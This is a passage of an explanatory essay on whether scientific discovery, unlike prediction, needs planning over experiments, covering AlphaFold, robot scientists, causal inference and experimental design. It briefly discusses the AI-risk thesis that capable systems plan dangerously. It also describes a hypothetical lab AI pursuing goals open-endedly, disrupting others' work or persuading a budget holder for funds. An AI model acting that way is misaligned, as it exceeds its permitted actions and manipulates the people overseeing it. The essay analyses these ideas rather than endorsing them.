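# Whether scientific discovery, unlike prediction, requires planning over experiments

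## What does it mean to say that discovery needs planning and prediction does not?

Scientific discovery means finding out something about the world that nobody knew before. A researcher usually works in a cycle, choosing a possible answer to a question, designing an experiment to test it, running the experiment, interpreting the result and deciding what to try next. Prediction is one of the skills used in this cycle. In the narrow sense, it means estimating a quantity whose type, inputs and measure of success somebody fixed in advance, such as tomorrow's rainfall in a town or the shape of a protein. Machine learning has become very good at prediction in several sciences, and engineers are now building systems meant to take over the rest of the cycle.

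Does the rest of the cycle need planning, that is, choosing actions by comparing their consequences? The question interests statisticians and philosophers of science, and also people who study the risks of advanced AI, because some of them think the danger comes from planning.

Their worry rests on what can be called the consequentialism thesis, the claim that any sufficiently capable system must choose its actions for their predicted outcomes. (In ethics, consequentialism is a doctrine about right and wrong, but here the word only describes how a system picks what to do.) The thesis's best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a hard task has many ways to fail and few to succeed, so anything that reliably succeeds must in effect be searching for the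 steps that lead to success, and that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever people built it for. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a critical blog review of the book, says that, in their view, a computer has no desires of its own but people can reason about an advanced one as though it did. The reviewer grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but doubts the earlier step in the argument, that such an AI would result.

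Critics dispute different parts of the thesis. *The Resource Frame*, an essay in Eric Drexler's newsletter, accepts that an AI system may reason and plan very well but denies that it must therefore have goals of its own. Other critics deny that great capability needs planning at all, and they usually cite AlphaFold. Biologists had studied how proteins fold for about fifty years. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence without choosing any actions along the way, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

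Defenders of the thesis can reply that AlphaFold is too narrow to count as "sufficiently capable". That is fair, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because they can dismiss any harmless success as not capable enough. A more interesting reply is that prediction is only part of science. Somebody still has to decide which hypotheses deserve attention and how to tell them apart. Designing an experiment means searching for a set-up whose results depend on which hypothesis is true, and choosing a set-up by its expected results is planning.

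### What AlphaFold does, and what people did first

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, estimates the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each part of the chain. Software first gathers related sequences from other organisms, because positions that tend to change together in evolution are often close together in the folded protein. A neural network then predicts the shape from these sequences, feeding its draft back into itself several times without any new measurements between passes.

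The network learned to do this mainly from shapes that laboratories had already worked out. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, held about 170,000 structures by 2020, according to Zakharova's *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. Most came from X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance and cryo-electron microscopy, which are slow and costly and do not work for every protein. DeepMind also trained the network on its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured. The public database of AlphaFold's predictions now covers more than 200 million proteins.

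In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) writes that a predictive model generally receives its problem, a fixed representation of inputs and outputs, training data and a measure of success from outside. King, who led the work on the first robot scientists, also calls such models the most visible successes of AI in science. AlphaFold received all four. Biologists had posed the problem decades earlier, the inputs were protein sequences and the outputs were coordinates, and the training data was already in an archive. The measure of success came from CASP, a protein prediction contest held since 1994. Entrants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released, so they cannot fit their models to the answers. At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of a typical protein to within about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while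 the next-best entrant was off by 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold chose no experiments, but the people who produced the 170,000 structures in the archive did. They picked a protein, chose a method of measuring it and prepared a suitable sample, which for X-ray work meant getting the protein to crystallise. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* says structural biologists were mined for training data, and adds that there is no "Cancer Data Bank" to mine next. This is a good argument that AlphaFold's success depended on other people's planning, but a weaker one that a system must itself plan to make discoveries, because anyone can use an existing archive and nobody knows in advance how much can still be discovered from it.

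AlphaFold has also replaced some experiments. Zakharova notes that most biologists who use a predicted structure take it from the database and build on it without first checking it in the laboratory. In one drug-discovery project that she cites, a team combined AlphaFold's predicted structures with other software that proposed disease targets and candidate molecules, and tested only the selected molecules in biological assays. The team still needed experiments to determine whether the molecules worked, but it ran fewer of them, and later in the process.

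### The discovery loop

The discovery loop is the cycle of choosing a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it, interpreting the result and choosing again. A simple example is finding which gene makes a given enzyme. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction in a cell, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a protein. Biochemists may know that baker's yeast carries out a certain reaction, such as one step in making a nutrient it needs, but not which of its roughly six thousand genes is responsible. King and his colleagues built Adam, their first robot scientist, to work on questions of this type.

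The loop starts with possible answers. Other organisms have genes for the same enzyme, and a search for similar stretches of yeast DNA might turn up a dozen candidate genes. Each one gives a hypothesis, such as "Gene 7 makes the enzyme." Adam stored its hypotheses, and the biology it needed to reason about them, as statements in formal logic.

The next step is to design the experiment. If gene 7 makes the enzyme, a strain of yeast without gene 7 cannot make the nutrient, so it should grow poorly in a broth that lacks the nutrient and recover when someone adds it. A rich broth would be useless, because every hypothesis predicts good growth in it. The experimenter needs skill to find conditions under which the hypotheses predict different results.

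A good deal goes wrong in running experiments. King's examples include software that wrongly translates a sound design for the instrument, and a robot whose arm fails to carry out a correct command.

Interpreting a result is harder than reading off a number. If the strain without gene 7 grows normally, gene 7 may have nothing to do with the enzyme, a second gene may make a spare copy of the enzyme, or the deletion may have failed. King lists telling a failed theory from a failed experiment among the abilities machines still need before they can work much more independently. Once the experimenter settles on an interpretation, they update the odds on the twelve hypotheses and use the new odds to choose the next experiment.

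This loop uses prediction throughout. An experimenter predicts growth under each hypothesis, and AlphaFold could help list the candidates by showing which of the twelve proteins has a pocket that would fit the molecule. But someone has to think of using AlphaFold, and its answer would still need a test. King holds that any break in the loop turns the system back into a tool. *Who's working on it*, an online essay on AI-controlled experiments, takes a similar view. It argues that models that rely on data collected by human scientists may find connections no person has noticed, but do not deserve to be called AI scientists until they work in a loop with physical experiments.

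A related essay, *You can't skip exploration*, imagines the world's best reasoner, inhumanly fast and with everyone else's general knowledge combined, and concludes that it would still have to do experiments to learn what it does not yet know. Better reasoning would help it choose better experiments, which the essay calls exploratory planning. The thought experiment makes a strong case that some questions require experiments, but it does not settle how much planning those experiments need, since a laboratory can work through a preset list.

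### King's four classes of system

People use "AI scientist" for almost anything that helps with research, and King proposes a stricter vocabulary. He says his classes overlap, so one machine may belong to two of them.

| Class | What the system does | What people still supply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Estimates an answer from given inputs | The problem, the data format, the training data, the score | AlphaFold |
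| Agentic system | Breaks a research goal into steps and works through them on a computer, with search, code and other tools | The objective, the tools, and often the laboratory work | The AI Scientist (2024), which goes from idea to finished paper in machine-learning research |
| Self-driving laboratory | Picks, runs and analyses physical experiments in a defined domain | The objective and the range of permitted experiments | Eve, a robot for early drug screening |
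| AI Scientist | Forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its beliefs | For Adam, a narrow and highly structured domain | Adam |

By King's definitions, the program called The AI Scientist is an agentic system rather than an AI Scientist, because it runs entirely on a computer. A self-driving laboratory need not have hypotheses in any interesting sense. Eve's successors, for example, may search for the mixture with the highest yield without testing any explanation for its yield.

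The most important distinction for planning is between predictive models and the other classes. A predictive model's output does not affect which data it receives next. When a self-driving laboratory chooses an experiment, it is choosing its next observation, and some choices are better than others.

A second distinction, which writers often confuse with the first, is between systems that work on a problem somebody gave them and systems that find their own. Battleday and Gershman (2024) call the former the "easy problem" of science, optimisation that people have specified in advance, and the latter the "hard problem", which they thought beyond the algorithms of the time. A system can choose its experiments without choosing its problem, as Adam did when it studied yeast. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that existing methods,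 including closed-loop laboratories, generally take the task, the constraints and the evaluation criteria as given. King agrees that today's systems mostly work in domains that people chose, with instruments, hypothesis languages and permitted actions largely settled beforehand.

### Four grades of planning

"Planning" can mean anything from writing a shopping list to organizing a military campaign, and much of the disagreement about discovery comes from people having different kinds of planning in mind. We can separate four levels of planning and apply each to the yeast problem, using invented figures. Suppose exactly one of twelve candidate genes makes the enzyme. Based on similarity to known genes, one candidate has a 30% chance of being the right one, another has 20%, and the remaining ten have 5% each. The laboratory has ten weeks, and testing the growth of one strain takes a week.

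The lowest grade of planning is a fixed list of experiments. Somebody chooses ten strains before the work starts, and the laboratory tests all ten, even if the second gives a clear answer. The person who wrote the list may have thought hard about it, but the results don't affect which experiments are run.

One-step selection, which statisticians also call greedy or myopic, uses everything learned so far to choose each experiment as if it were the last. A common rule is to choose the experiment with the largest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty the experimenter expects from it. This rule tests the 30% candidate first. If that strain grows normally, the probability of the 20% candidate rises to about 29%, and it is tested next. When results are this clear, one-step selection beats a sensibly ordered list only by stopping sooner. It helps more when a result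 is unexpected. If a strain grows at half speed, for example, two genes may be sharing the work, contrary to what everyone assumed, and the experimenter can respond by testing a strain that lacks both.

Look-ahead planning values an experiment for what it makes possible later as well as for its own result. For example, a chemical test might measure the enzyme directly in a drop of cell extract. It takes four weeks to set up, and the setup reveals nothing about which gene is responsible, but afterwards the laboratory can test three strains a week. One-step selection never starts the setup, because a growth test is always more informative in any given week. A laboratory that looks ahead tests the two favourites in the first two weeks. If both fail, it spends four weeks setting up the chemical test and uses it on the other ten candidates in the remaining four weeks, so it is sure of an answer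 in time. One-step selection tests only ten candidates and has a 90% chance of an answer, so on these figures planning ahead gives a real but modest advantage.

The highest grade is open-ended goal pursuit, which means working towards an outcome in the world by whatever steps serve it, including steps nobody listed in advance. Here the outcome is that the laboratory knows the gene. A system at this grade might find a company that sells the chemical test ready-made, or write to a group abroad that has already built the strains. It might also rearrange the robot's schedule in a way that sets back somebody else's project, or persuade the budget holder to fund another month. A resourceful postdoctoral researcher does several of these things in an ordinary year. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the same sort of behaviour when the stakes are higher and the judgement is worse.

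The grades differ in more than how far ahead a system looks. Look-ahead planning considers more moves ahead than one-step selection does, while open-ended goal pursuit differs from both in which moves are available. A chess program, for example, looks many moves ahead but considers only legal chess moves. So evidence that discovery benefits from looking several experiments ahead would not by itself show that it benefits from open-ended goal pursuit, and the consequentialism thesis bears on risk only if discovery requires something close to open-ended goal pursuit.

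King's own scale grades autonomy from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. At level 3, the system chooses and runs experiments, while people set the question, the available actions and the boundaries. At level 5, it identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods with no human involvement. A laboratory could be at level 3 whether it used one-step selection or planned twenty experiments ahead. Level 5 is closer to open-ended goal pursuit, though a system could conceivably be free to invent any concept and still have only one laboratory bench to work with.

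### Who can make a discovery?

The meaning of "discovery" is still unsettled, and the choice of definition can decide the argument. If a discovery is defined as the result of a completed loop, then discovery requires experiments that somebody chose and AlphaFold is irrelevant, but we learn nothing about intelligence from that conclusion because it follows from the definition.

Philosophers have mostly debated whether a discoverer must understand what it has found, rather than whether it must plan. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, call the view that it must understand "Cognitivist". Cognitivists require some mixture of competence in the field, awareness of one's own strengths and limits, and general knowledge of the domain, and they conclude that present AI systems discover nothing. Two cases make the view attractive. In 1974, farmers digging a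 well in Lintong County, China, struck fragments of the Terracotta Army, but hardly anyone says that they made a scientific discovery. Everyone says that Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler, Farish Jenkins and their teams made one in 2004, when they found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil between fish and four-legged animals, after years of searching Arctic outcrops that they had reason to think promising.

Duede and Friedman answer with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a recurring smudge on the chart recorder of a new radio telescope. She thought of it as "scruff", could not explain it, and learned what it meant only after taking it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. It was the first pulsar ever detected, and it would be absurd to deny that she discovered it. They propose that something is a discovery if it successfully negotiates a gap in what is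 known. Some discoveries reveal a gap, as the pulsar did. Others bridge one by solving a well-specified problem whose solution had been out of reach. Duede and Friedman count protein structure prediction among these. They add that crediting AI with a discovery does not make it a scientist or a candidate for prizes.

A Cognitivist could fairly say that the pulsar case is limited evidence, because Bell Burnell had some competence, if not yet an astrophysicist's. She knew the recorder's normal output well enough to see that the smudge did not belong, and she knew it was worth pursuing. The case does show that a discoverer can lack an explanation of the find at the time.

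Others treat understanding as an aim of science but not as a condition of discovery. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that finds the best battery material. That would be a discovery, but chemists would not have gained understanding unless they could use the underlying principles elsewhere. The same applies to AlphaFold, which the essay compares to an oracle. Zakharova thinks AlphaFold's output is still scientific knowledge, though no human can access the principles behind it, because researchers rightly trust it and it is used in science more widely.

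None of these positions requires a discoverer to plan. Cognitivists would deny that AlphaFold is a discoverer because it lacks competence, not because it doesn't choose experiments, and Duede and Friedman count it as one. Their broader usage is more convenient for asking about planning. On that usage, a discovery is a finding that is new to science and sound enough for others to build on, whoever or whatever produced it. We can then ask which discoveries require a system to choose experiments, and how well it has to choose them. After seeing the smudge, Bell Burnell chose to keep collecting data, and Duede and Friedman remark that a suitably programmed machine with no capacity for reflection might well have done the same.

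## Can discoveries be made from existing data, without choosing experiments?

Bell Burnell could take more readings with her telescope, but many other discoverers have worked from records that somebody else had already made, often for a different purpose. Their cases best support the idea that discoveries can be made without choosing experiments.

### Discoveries from other people's records

In 1609 the German astronomer Johannes Kepler announced that Mars travels around the Sun in an ellipse, which he worked out from the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. According to Michigan State University's *Tycho & Kepler*, Tycho measured the positions of the planets for twenty years at his observatory, Uraniborg, and corrected for the way his instruments bent. Kepler credited Tycho in the title of his book, which is given in English in the European Space Agency's slides *Tycho Brahe*.

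So Tycho chose which observations to make. Earlier astronomers had made very few, and Copernicus, as ESA notes, observed only sporadically. Tycho also wanted to test a theory. If Copernicus was right, Mars should be closer to the Earth than the Sun is when Mars stands opposite the Sun in the sky. In Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred system, Mars is always farther away than the Sun. Tycho therefore ran campaigns to observe Mars when it was opposite the Sun. In 1587 he believed he had found the Copernican distance, but the result came from errors in his correction for the atmosphere's bending of light. His campaigns failed as a test of Copernicus but gave Kepler good records of Mars.

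The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, calls Kepler's task a nearly pure problem of data analysis. It was still very hard, because Tycho's records gave the direction of Mars as seen from a moving Earth. Kepler needed the Earth's orbit to work out that of Mars, and he knew neither exactly. He noticed that Mars returns to the same place in its orbit every 687 days, so he could triangulate that place from two observations 687 days apart, when the Earth was in different positions.

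Panchekha tried the problem on ChatGPT Pro. He simulated thirty years of daily sightings, about ten times as precise as Tycho's, and told the system that they came from a "nanocircuit" so that it could not just remember the answer. After 67 minutes it had found something like a Sun-centred model built from circles, but no ellipses. This was one informal run, and Panchekha admits that he may have made the task too hard by not saying that the numbers were positions on a sphere. The result is weak evidence about newer models, but it does show that most of the work of discovery can remain even when the right data are available.

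In 1986, Don Swanson made a discovery without taking any measurements. People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers and toes in the cold. One body of medical research connected the syndrome with thick, slow-flowing blood, and another connected fish oil with thinner blood. As King recounts, no publication linked fish oil to Raynaud's directly. Swanson put the two literatures together and proposed the link. Medical researchers in separate fields had chosen all the measurements without his question in mind. But Swanson's link was a hypothesis, and finding out whether fish oil helps patients requires giving it to them.

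Computers have also found laws in tables of numbers. The BACON programs, which Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon described in 1987, used simple rules. If two quantities rose together, the programs tried their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, they tried their product. If the result was the same in every row, they reported a law. Rules like these lead from a table of the planets to Kepler's third law in three steps. Below, D is a planet's distance from the Sun, counting the Earth's as 1, and P is the length of its year in Earth years.

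| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance D and period P rise together, so BACON tries D/P. That falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. King thinks BACON mattered more for showing that part of discovery is a search through explicit steps than for the laws it recovered. The search was easy, though, partly because astronomers had already measured the distances and periods, and whoever entered the data had left out the planets' brightness and colour. Żytkow later worked on having programs collect their own observations, and in 1990 he and other colleagues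 made the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly.

### What observation alone cannot settle

Kepler's ellipses and BACON's laws describe how quantities are related. Many scientific questions are about what would happen if someone changed something, and even unlimited observations may not answer them.

Suppose X records whether a certain gene is on in a cell, and Y records whether the cell is swollen. Biologists look at a great many cells and find that the gene is on in half of them and that Y matches X in 80% of them.

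| | Swollen (Y = 1) | Not swollen (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gene on (X = 1) | 40% | 10% |
| Gene off (X = 0) | 10% | 40% |

If the gene causes the swelling, we can imitate this by tossing a fair coin to set X, then letting Y copy X 80% of the time and take the opposite value otherwise. If the swelling switches on the gene, we can toss the coin for Y and let X copy Y in the same way. Both procedures produce the same table, so they give the same probability to any set of cells the biologists might look at. Even a million more cells would not change the odds between the two explanations.

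A hidden cause would also fit the data. If half the cells have an infection, and X and Y each match the infection about 89% of the time, independently of one another, then X and Y match each other 80% of the time, which gives the same table.

Now the biologists take a fresh batch of cells and switch the gene on. If the gene causes swelling, 80% of the cells swell. If swelling switches on the gene, forcing the gene on doesn't change cell size, and 50% are swollen, as before. In a batch of twenty cells, that is about sixteen swollen cells versus ten, so a small experiment can distinguish two explanations that a million observations could not. If the hidden infection is the cause, 50% would also be swollen. To distinguish that explanation from swelling switching on the gene, the biologists would have to make some cells swell and check whether the gene switches on.

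The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability of swelling among cells where the gene happens to be on, which is 0.8 on all three accounts. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability of swelling when somebody switches the gene on, which is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.5, depending on the account. Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) and other works label seeing, doing and imagining. The paper's example of seeing is what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom, and its example of doing is whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. It places supervised learning, the method DeepMind used to train AlphaFold, at the level of seeing.

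In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) give the causal hierarchy theorem, which holds that knowledge at one level is not, in general, enough to answer questions at the level above. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that for any causal model that answers the seeing questions correctly, there is another that gives the same answers to those questions but different answers about doing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) goes further for the step from seeing to doing, concluding that, without assumptions, observed frequencies never determine all the effects of interventions.

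Experiments have limits too. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl points out that we cannot rerun a drug trial on the people who took the drug to see how they would have done without it. Such questions belong to Pearl's level of imagining, and even a perfect set of experiments does not generally answer them.

### Assumptions that make observation enough

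The theorem concerns what follows from data alone, but researchers usually have assumptions as well. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe causal inference as a field that needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations. Such assumptions rule out some rival models, sometimes leaving only one answer.

In a natural experiment, something other than the researcher sets X, for reasons unrelated to Y. Suppose a faulty incubator had switched the gene on in some batches of cells but not others. The biologists could compare the batches and learn what their own experiment would have taught them. But they would have to assume that the fault did not make cells swell in any other way, which they could not confirm from the table.

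Researchers can also correct for a common cause of the treatment and the result, called a confounder, if they have measured it. Suppose half the patients with some disease have a severe case, and doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 70% to 90% in mild ones. Because most treated patients have severe cases, only 58% of them recover, against 62% of the untreated, and the drug looks harmful. Weighting severe and mild cases equally, as they occur among all patients, gives recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 50% without it, which is what a randomised trial would find. Statisticians call this back-door adjustment, and *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) presents it as a way to remove the effect of a known confounder. It gives the wrong answer if the doctors' decisions also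 depended on something unrecorded that affects recovery.

The noise in the data can sometimes reveal which of two variables is the cause. Suppose we roll a die and call the number X, then toss a coin and let Y be X on heads and X + 1 on tails. The noise in Y is the same whatever X is, but if we try to work out X from Y, the noise depends on Y. If Y is 4, X is equally likely to be 3 or 4, but if Y is 7, X must be 6. If we assume that the noise is the same for every value of the cause, we can conclude from the data alone that X is the cause. This method doesn't work for the gene example, because X and Y disagree 20% of the time whichever one we start from. It also fails for straight-line relationships in which the cause and the noise both follow bell curves.

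### Can a good predictor of orbits find Newton's law?

Astronomers cannot move planets, so the theory of gravity is a natural case for asking how far prediction can go. Kepler could predict where Mars would be. Newton's later law gives the force between any two bodies, so it also applies to moons, falling apples and a planet in a hypothetical new position. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained only to predict where planets will be would also learn Newton's law.

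Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. On systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, and its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet has not moved.

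The test for Newton's law assumes that how a learner generalises from a few examples shows what it has learned. The researchers made 100 small data sets, each giving a different quantity calculated from a system's Newtonian state (its masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They briefly retrained the network on each and examined its predictions for other orbits. A learner that relied on the Newtonian state would make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The network often made different predictions for similar states, and similar predictions for very different ones.

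Vafa and colleagues also retrained the model to predict the force on a planet, using simulated systems, and then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. This kind of search is called symbolic regression, which King notes is also the current name for BACON's task. The correct formula multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsense, three of which left out distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when run on a simple learner given the true state as input.

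Networks trained on the board game Othello provide a clue to what goes wrong. When a network that predicted legal moves almost perfectly was retrained to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. It had learned only what it needed to know about the board to predict legal moves.

Three commercial language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly did poorly on a smaller version of the force test. They were given the forces at ten of the 450 points on each orbit and had to fill in the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces. Newer models have since replaced all three, so this finding is the least likely to last.

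The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the term "foundation model", which normally means a large model trained on huge amounts of data for many uses. The objection is fair, and it means the main result concerns narrow predictors. A more serious problem, and another example of the limit on observation, is that the network could not have known the planets' masses. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the orbit contains no information about that mass, because a light planet and a heavy one follow the same orbit around a much heavier star. The comparison learner had the masses as inputs.

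The missing masses cannot be the whole explanation. In the formula search, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two sample forces from each test system, which is enough for a learner that has the right law to work out the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly affect each other's motion. That network did about as badly, and its formula made the force shrink exponentially with distance.

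In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the network's input was encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. After training, a circular orbit still appeared as a few fuzzy clouds in the network's internal codes. Liu and colleagues instead used plain numbers as coordinates and added a little noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

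When the network could see 100 past positions, it recovered Kepler's description of the orbit better than Newton's. Its internal activity contained the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, but the force only roughly. When it could see only the current position and the one before, it contained the force almost exactly and the dimensions of the ellipse only roughly. The two-position limit works because two positions give the current position and velocity, which in Newton's mechanics are enough to determine what happens next.

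Liu and colleagues chose that limit because they knew Newton's mechanics, which makes the result less impressive as an example of discovery. They also gave every star the same mass, so the force in their simulation depended on distance alone. As they acknowledge, their method finds a quantity inside a network only when somebody knows to look for it, and their network never produced an explicit law. The Kepler-like network predicted better over long stretches, which is the most awkward result for anyone hoping that better prediction leads to deeper theory.

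None of these networks chose its observations, but that does not appear to be why they failed, since the data already contained the distances needed for Newton's law. People helped by restricting the kind of answer the network could learn. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier success of the same sort, in which a team recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

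### What happened when protein shapes became free

Biology is one field where we can see how much experimental work a good predictor makes unnecessary. Determining one protein structure in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000. Once AlphaFold 2's predictions were public, biologists could get a predicted structure for free.

In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, the economists Mohnen and Gans (2026) studied what laboratories did after AlphaFold's release. They counted the experimental structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank for 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. AlphaFold predicts some protein structures much better than others, so they measured the share of each protein that it predicts with good confidence. They then tested whether deposits grew faster after the release for the well-predicted proteins than for the others.

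Total deposits of structures rose by 41% for a fully covered protein, and follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. The number of first structures for proteins that had none did not rise, and the first structures that laboratories produced tended to be of proteins closely related to ones already solved. Laboratories are still very unlikely to work on a typical protein, since the sample averaged about one structure per protein every fifty years.

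Mohnen and Gans explain the pattern with two opposing effects. A free prediction removes much of the reason for an experiment that would only have shown a protein's basic shape, but it makes other experiments easier. In cryo-electron microscopy, for example, the experimenter often has to fit atoms into a blurred map, and a predicted shape is a good starting point. Deposits from this method rose significantly, while the effect on X-ray crystallography was indistinguishable from zero. Laboratories produced many more structures of kinds that AlphaFold 2 does not provide, showing a protein in a new position or attached to another molecule such as a drug. They produced fewer from unexplored protein families and fewer with entirely new folds.

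On this evidence, prediction redirected laboratory work more than it replaced it. The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. AlphaFold predicts best for proteins that biologists already know a lot about, and interest in those proteins might have grown anyway. Mohnen and Gans allow for this by letting proteins with different histories follow different trends. A harder problem is that laboratories may have moved their effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. The comparison would count that move as growth, so the 41% would overstate the rise in total work.

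Mohnen and Gans made their discovery from existing records. They used the release of AlphaFold 2 as a natural experiment, rather than running their own experiment on laboratories, and relied on an archive that biologists had built for other reasons. Their results also suggest a drawback of relying on archives. A laboratory that solves the structure of a protein unlike those already known gets only part of the benefit, because much of it goes to whoever trains the next predictor. If laboratories respond by staying close to familiar proteins, the archive will grow without adding many unfamiliar ones.

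### When a discovery needs an intervention

Existing data can be enough for a discovery when the rival hypotheses make different predictions about something already recorded. Kepler's best circular orbit missed some of Tycho's positions for Mars by about eight minutes of arc, a quarter of the width of the full Moon, so he could reject it using those records. AlphaFold could learn to predict a new protein's shape because the archive contained the shapes of related proteins. Mohnen and Gans could study the effect of a release that had already happened. Swanson could suggest from the papers he read that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's, but he could not show it, because those papers would have been the same whether or not fish oil helped.

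When rival explanations make the same predictions about all the existing data, someone has to intervene or wait for a chance event that distinguishes them. Intervening means choosing an action, but it need not mean planning far ahead. The biologists with the swollen cells can separate their three explanations with two experiments, one that switches on the gene and one that makes cells swell. They can choose both before they start and run them in either order. One-step selection, as with the yeast genes, would only let them stop sooner. Looking further ahead would gain them nothing here, since neither experiment makes the other easier to run or more informative.

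## How far ahead does a good experimenter have to look?

Planning ahead helps the yeast laboratory but not the biologists with the swollen cells. Statisticians who study experimental design can explain this difference quite precisely. They quantify how much they can expect to learn from a single experiment, then compare ways of choosing a series of experiments.

### What one experiment can be expected to teach

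Experimental design grew out of farming trials. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the field to the early twentieth century, when a good design usually meant one that made a statistical test as sensitive as possible. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley suggested judging an experiment by how much information it provides about the question. Computers of the time could not calculate this for most real problems, but faster machines and better algorithms have since made it practical.

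Lindley borrowed a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, called entropy. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. If one answer is 90% likely, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if the answer is certain, it is zero. The expected information gain of an experiment d is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the result:

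EIG(d) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | d) × H(θ | y, d)

Here θ (theta) is the unknown answer, y is a possible result, and the sum runs over all possible results.

In the earlier example of twelve candidate genes, one has a probability of 30%, one has 20% and ten have 5% each, so the laboratory's uncertainty is 3.15 bits. If it tests the 30% candidate, there is a 30% chance that the strain grows poorly, which leaves no uncertainty. If the strain grows normally, the uncertainty rises slightly, to 3.24 bits, because the most likely candidate has been ruled out. The expected uncertainty after the test is 0.7 × 3.24, or about 2.27 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.88 bits.

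The same calculation gives 0.72 bits for the 20% candidate and 0.29 for each of the others. A growth test in the rich broth gives zero bits. Testing a strain that lacks both favourites would give 1 bit, because the strain is as likely to grow poorly as normally. One-step selection would start with that test if the laboratory could make the strain.

The score depends on the laboratory's starting probabilities and on the question it has written down. The score measures uncertainty only among the listed answers, so it won't show whether the right gene is missing from the list.

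### Choosing a series of experiments

A batch is a list of experiments fixed in advance. The best batch is the one whose combined results are expected to give the most information. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, show that batch design and one-step selection are both simplified versions of a larger problem.

In the larger problem the experimenter looks for a policy, which is a rule that gives the next experiment for every situation the campaign might reach. Huan and Marzouk describe each situation by a state with two parts. One is the current set of probabilities. The other is anything physical that affects later choices, which for the yeast laboratory would be the number of weeks left and whether the chemical test is ready. The best policy satisfies a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard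 Bellman:

Jₖ(x) = max over d of E[ gₖ(x, y, d) + Jₖ₊₁(x′) ]

In this equation, x is the state before experiment k, and x′ is the state after the experimenter has run d and seen the result y. The term gₖ is the immediate reward, such as information gained minus the cost of the experiment, and E is the average over possible results. Jₖ(x) is the highest total reward the experimenter can expect from state x onwards. After the last experiment, J is the value of the final state.

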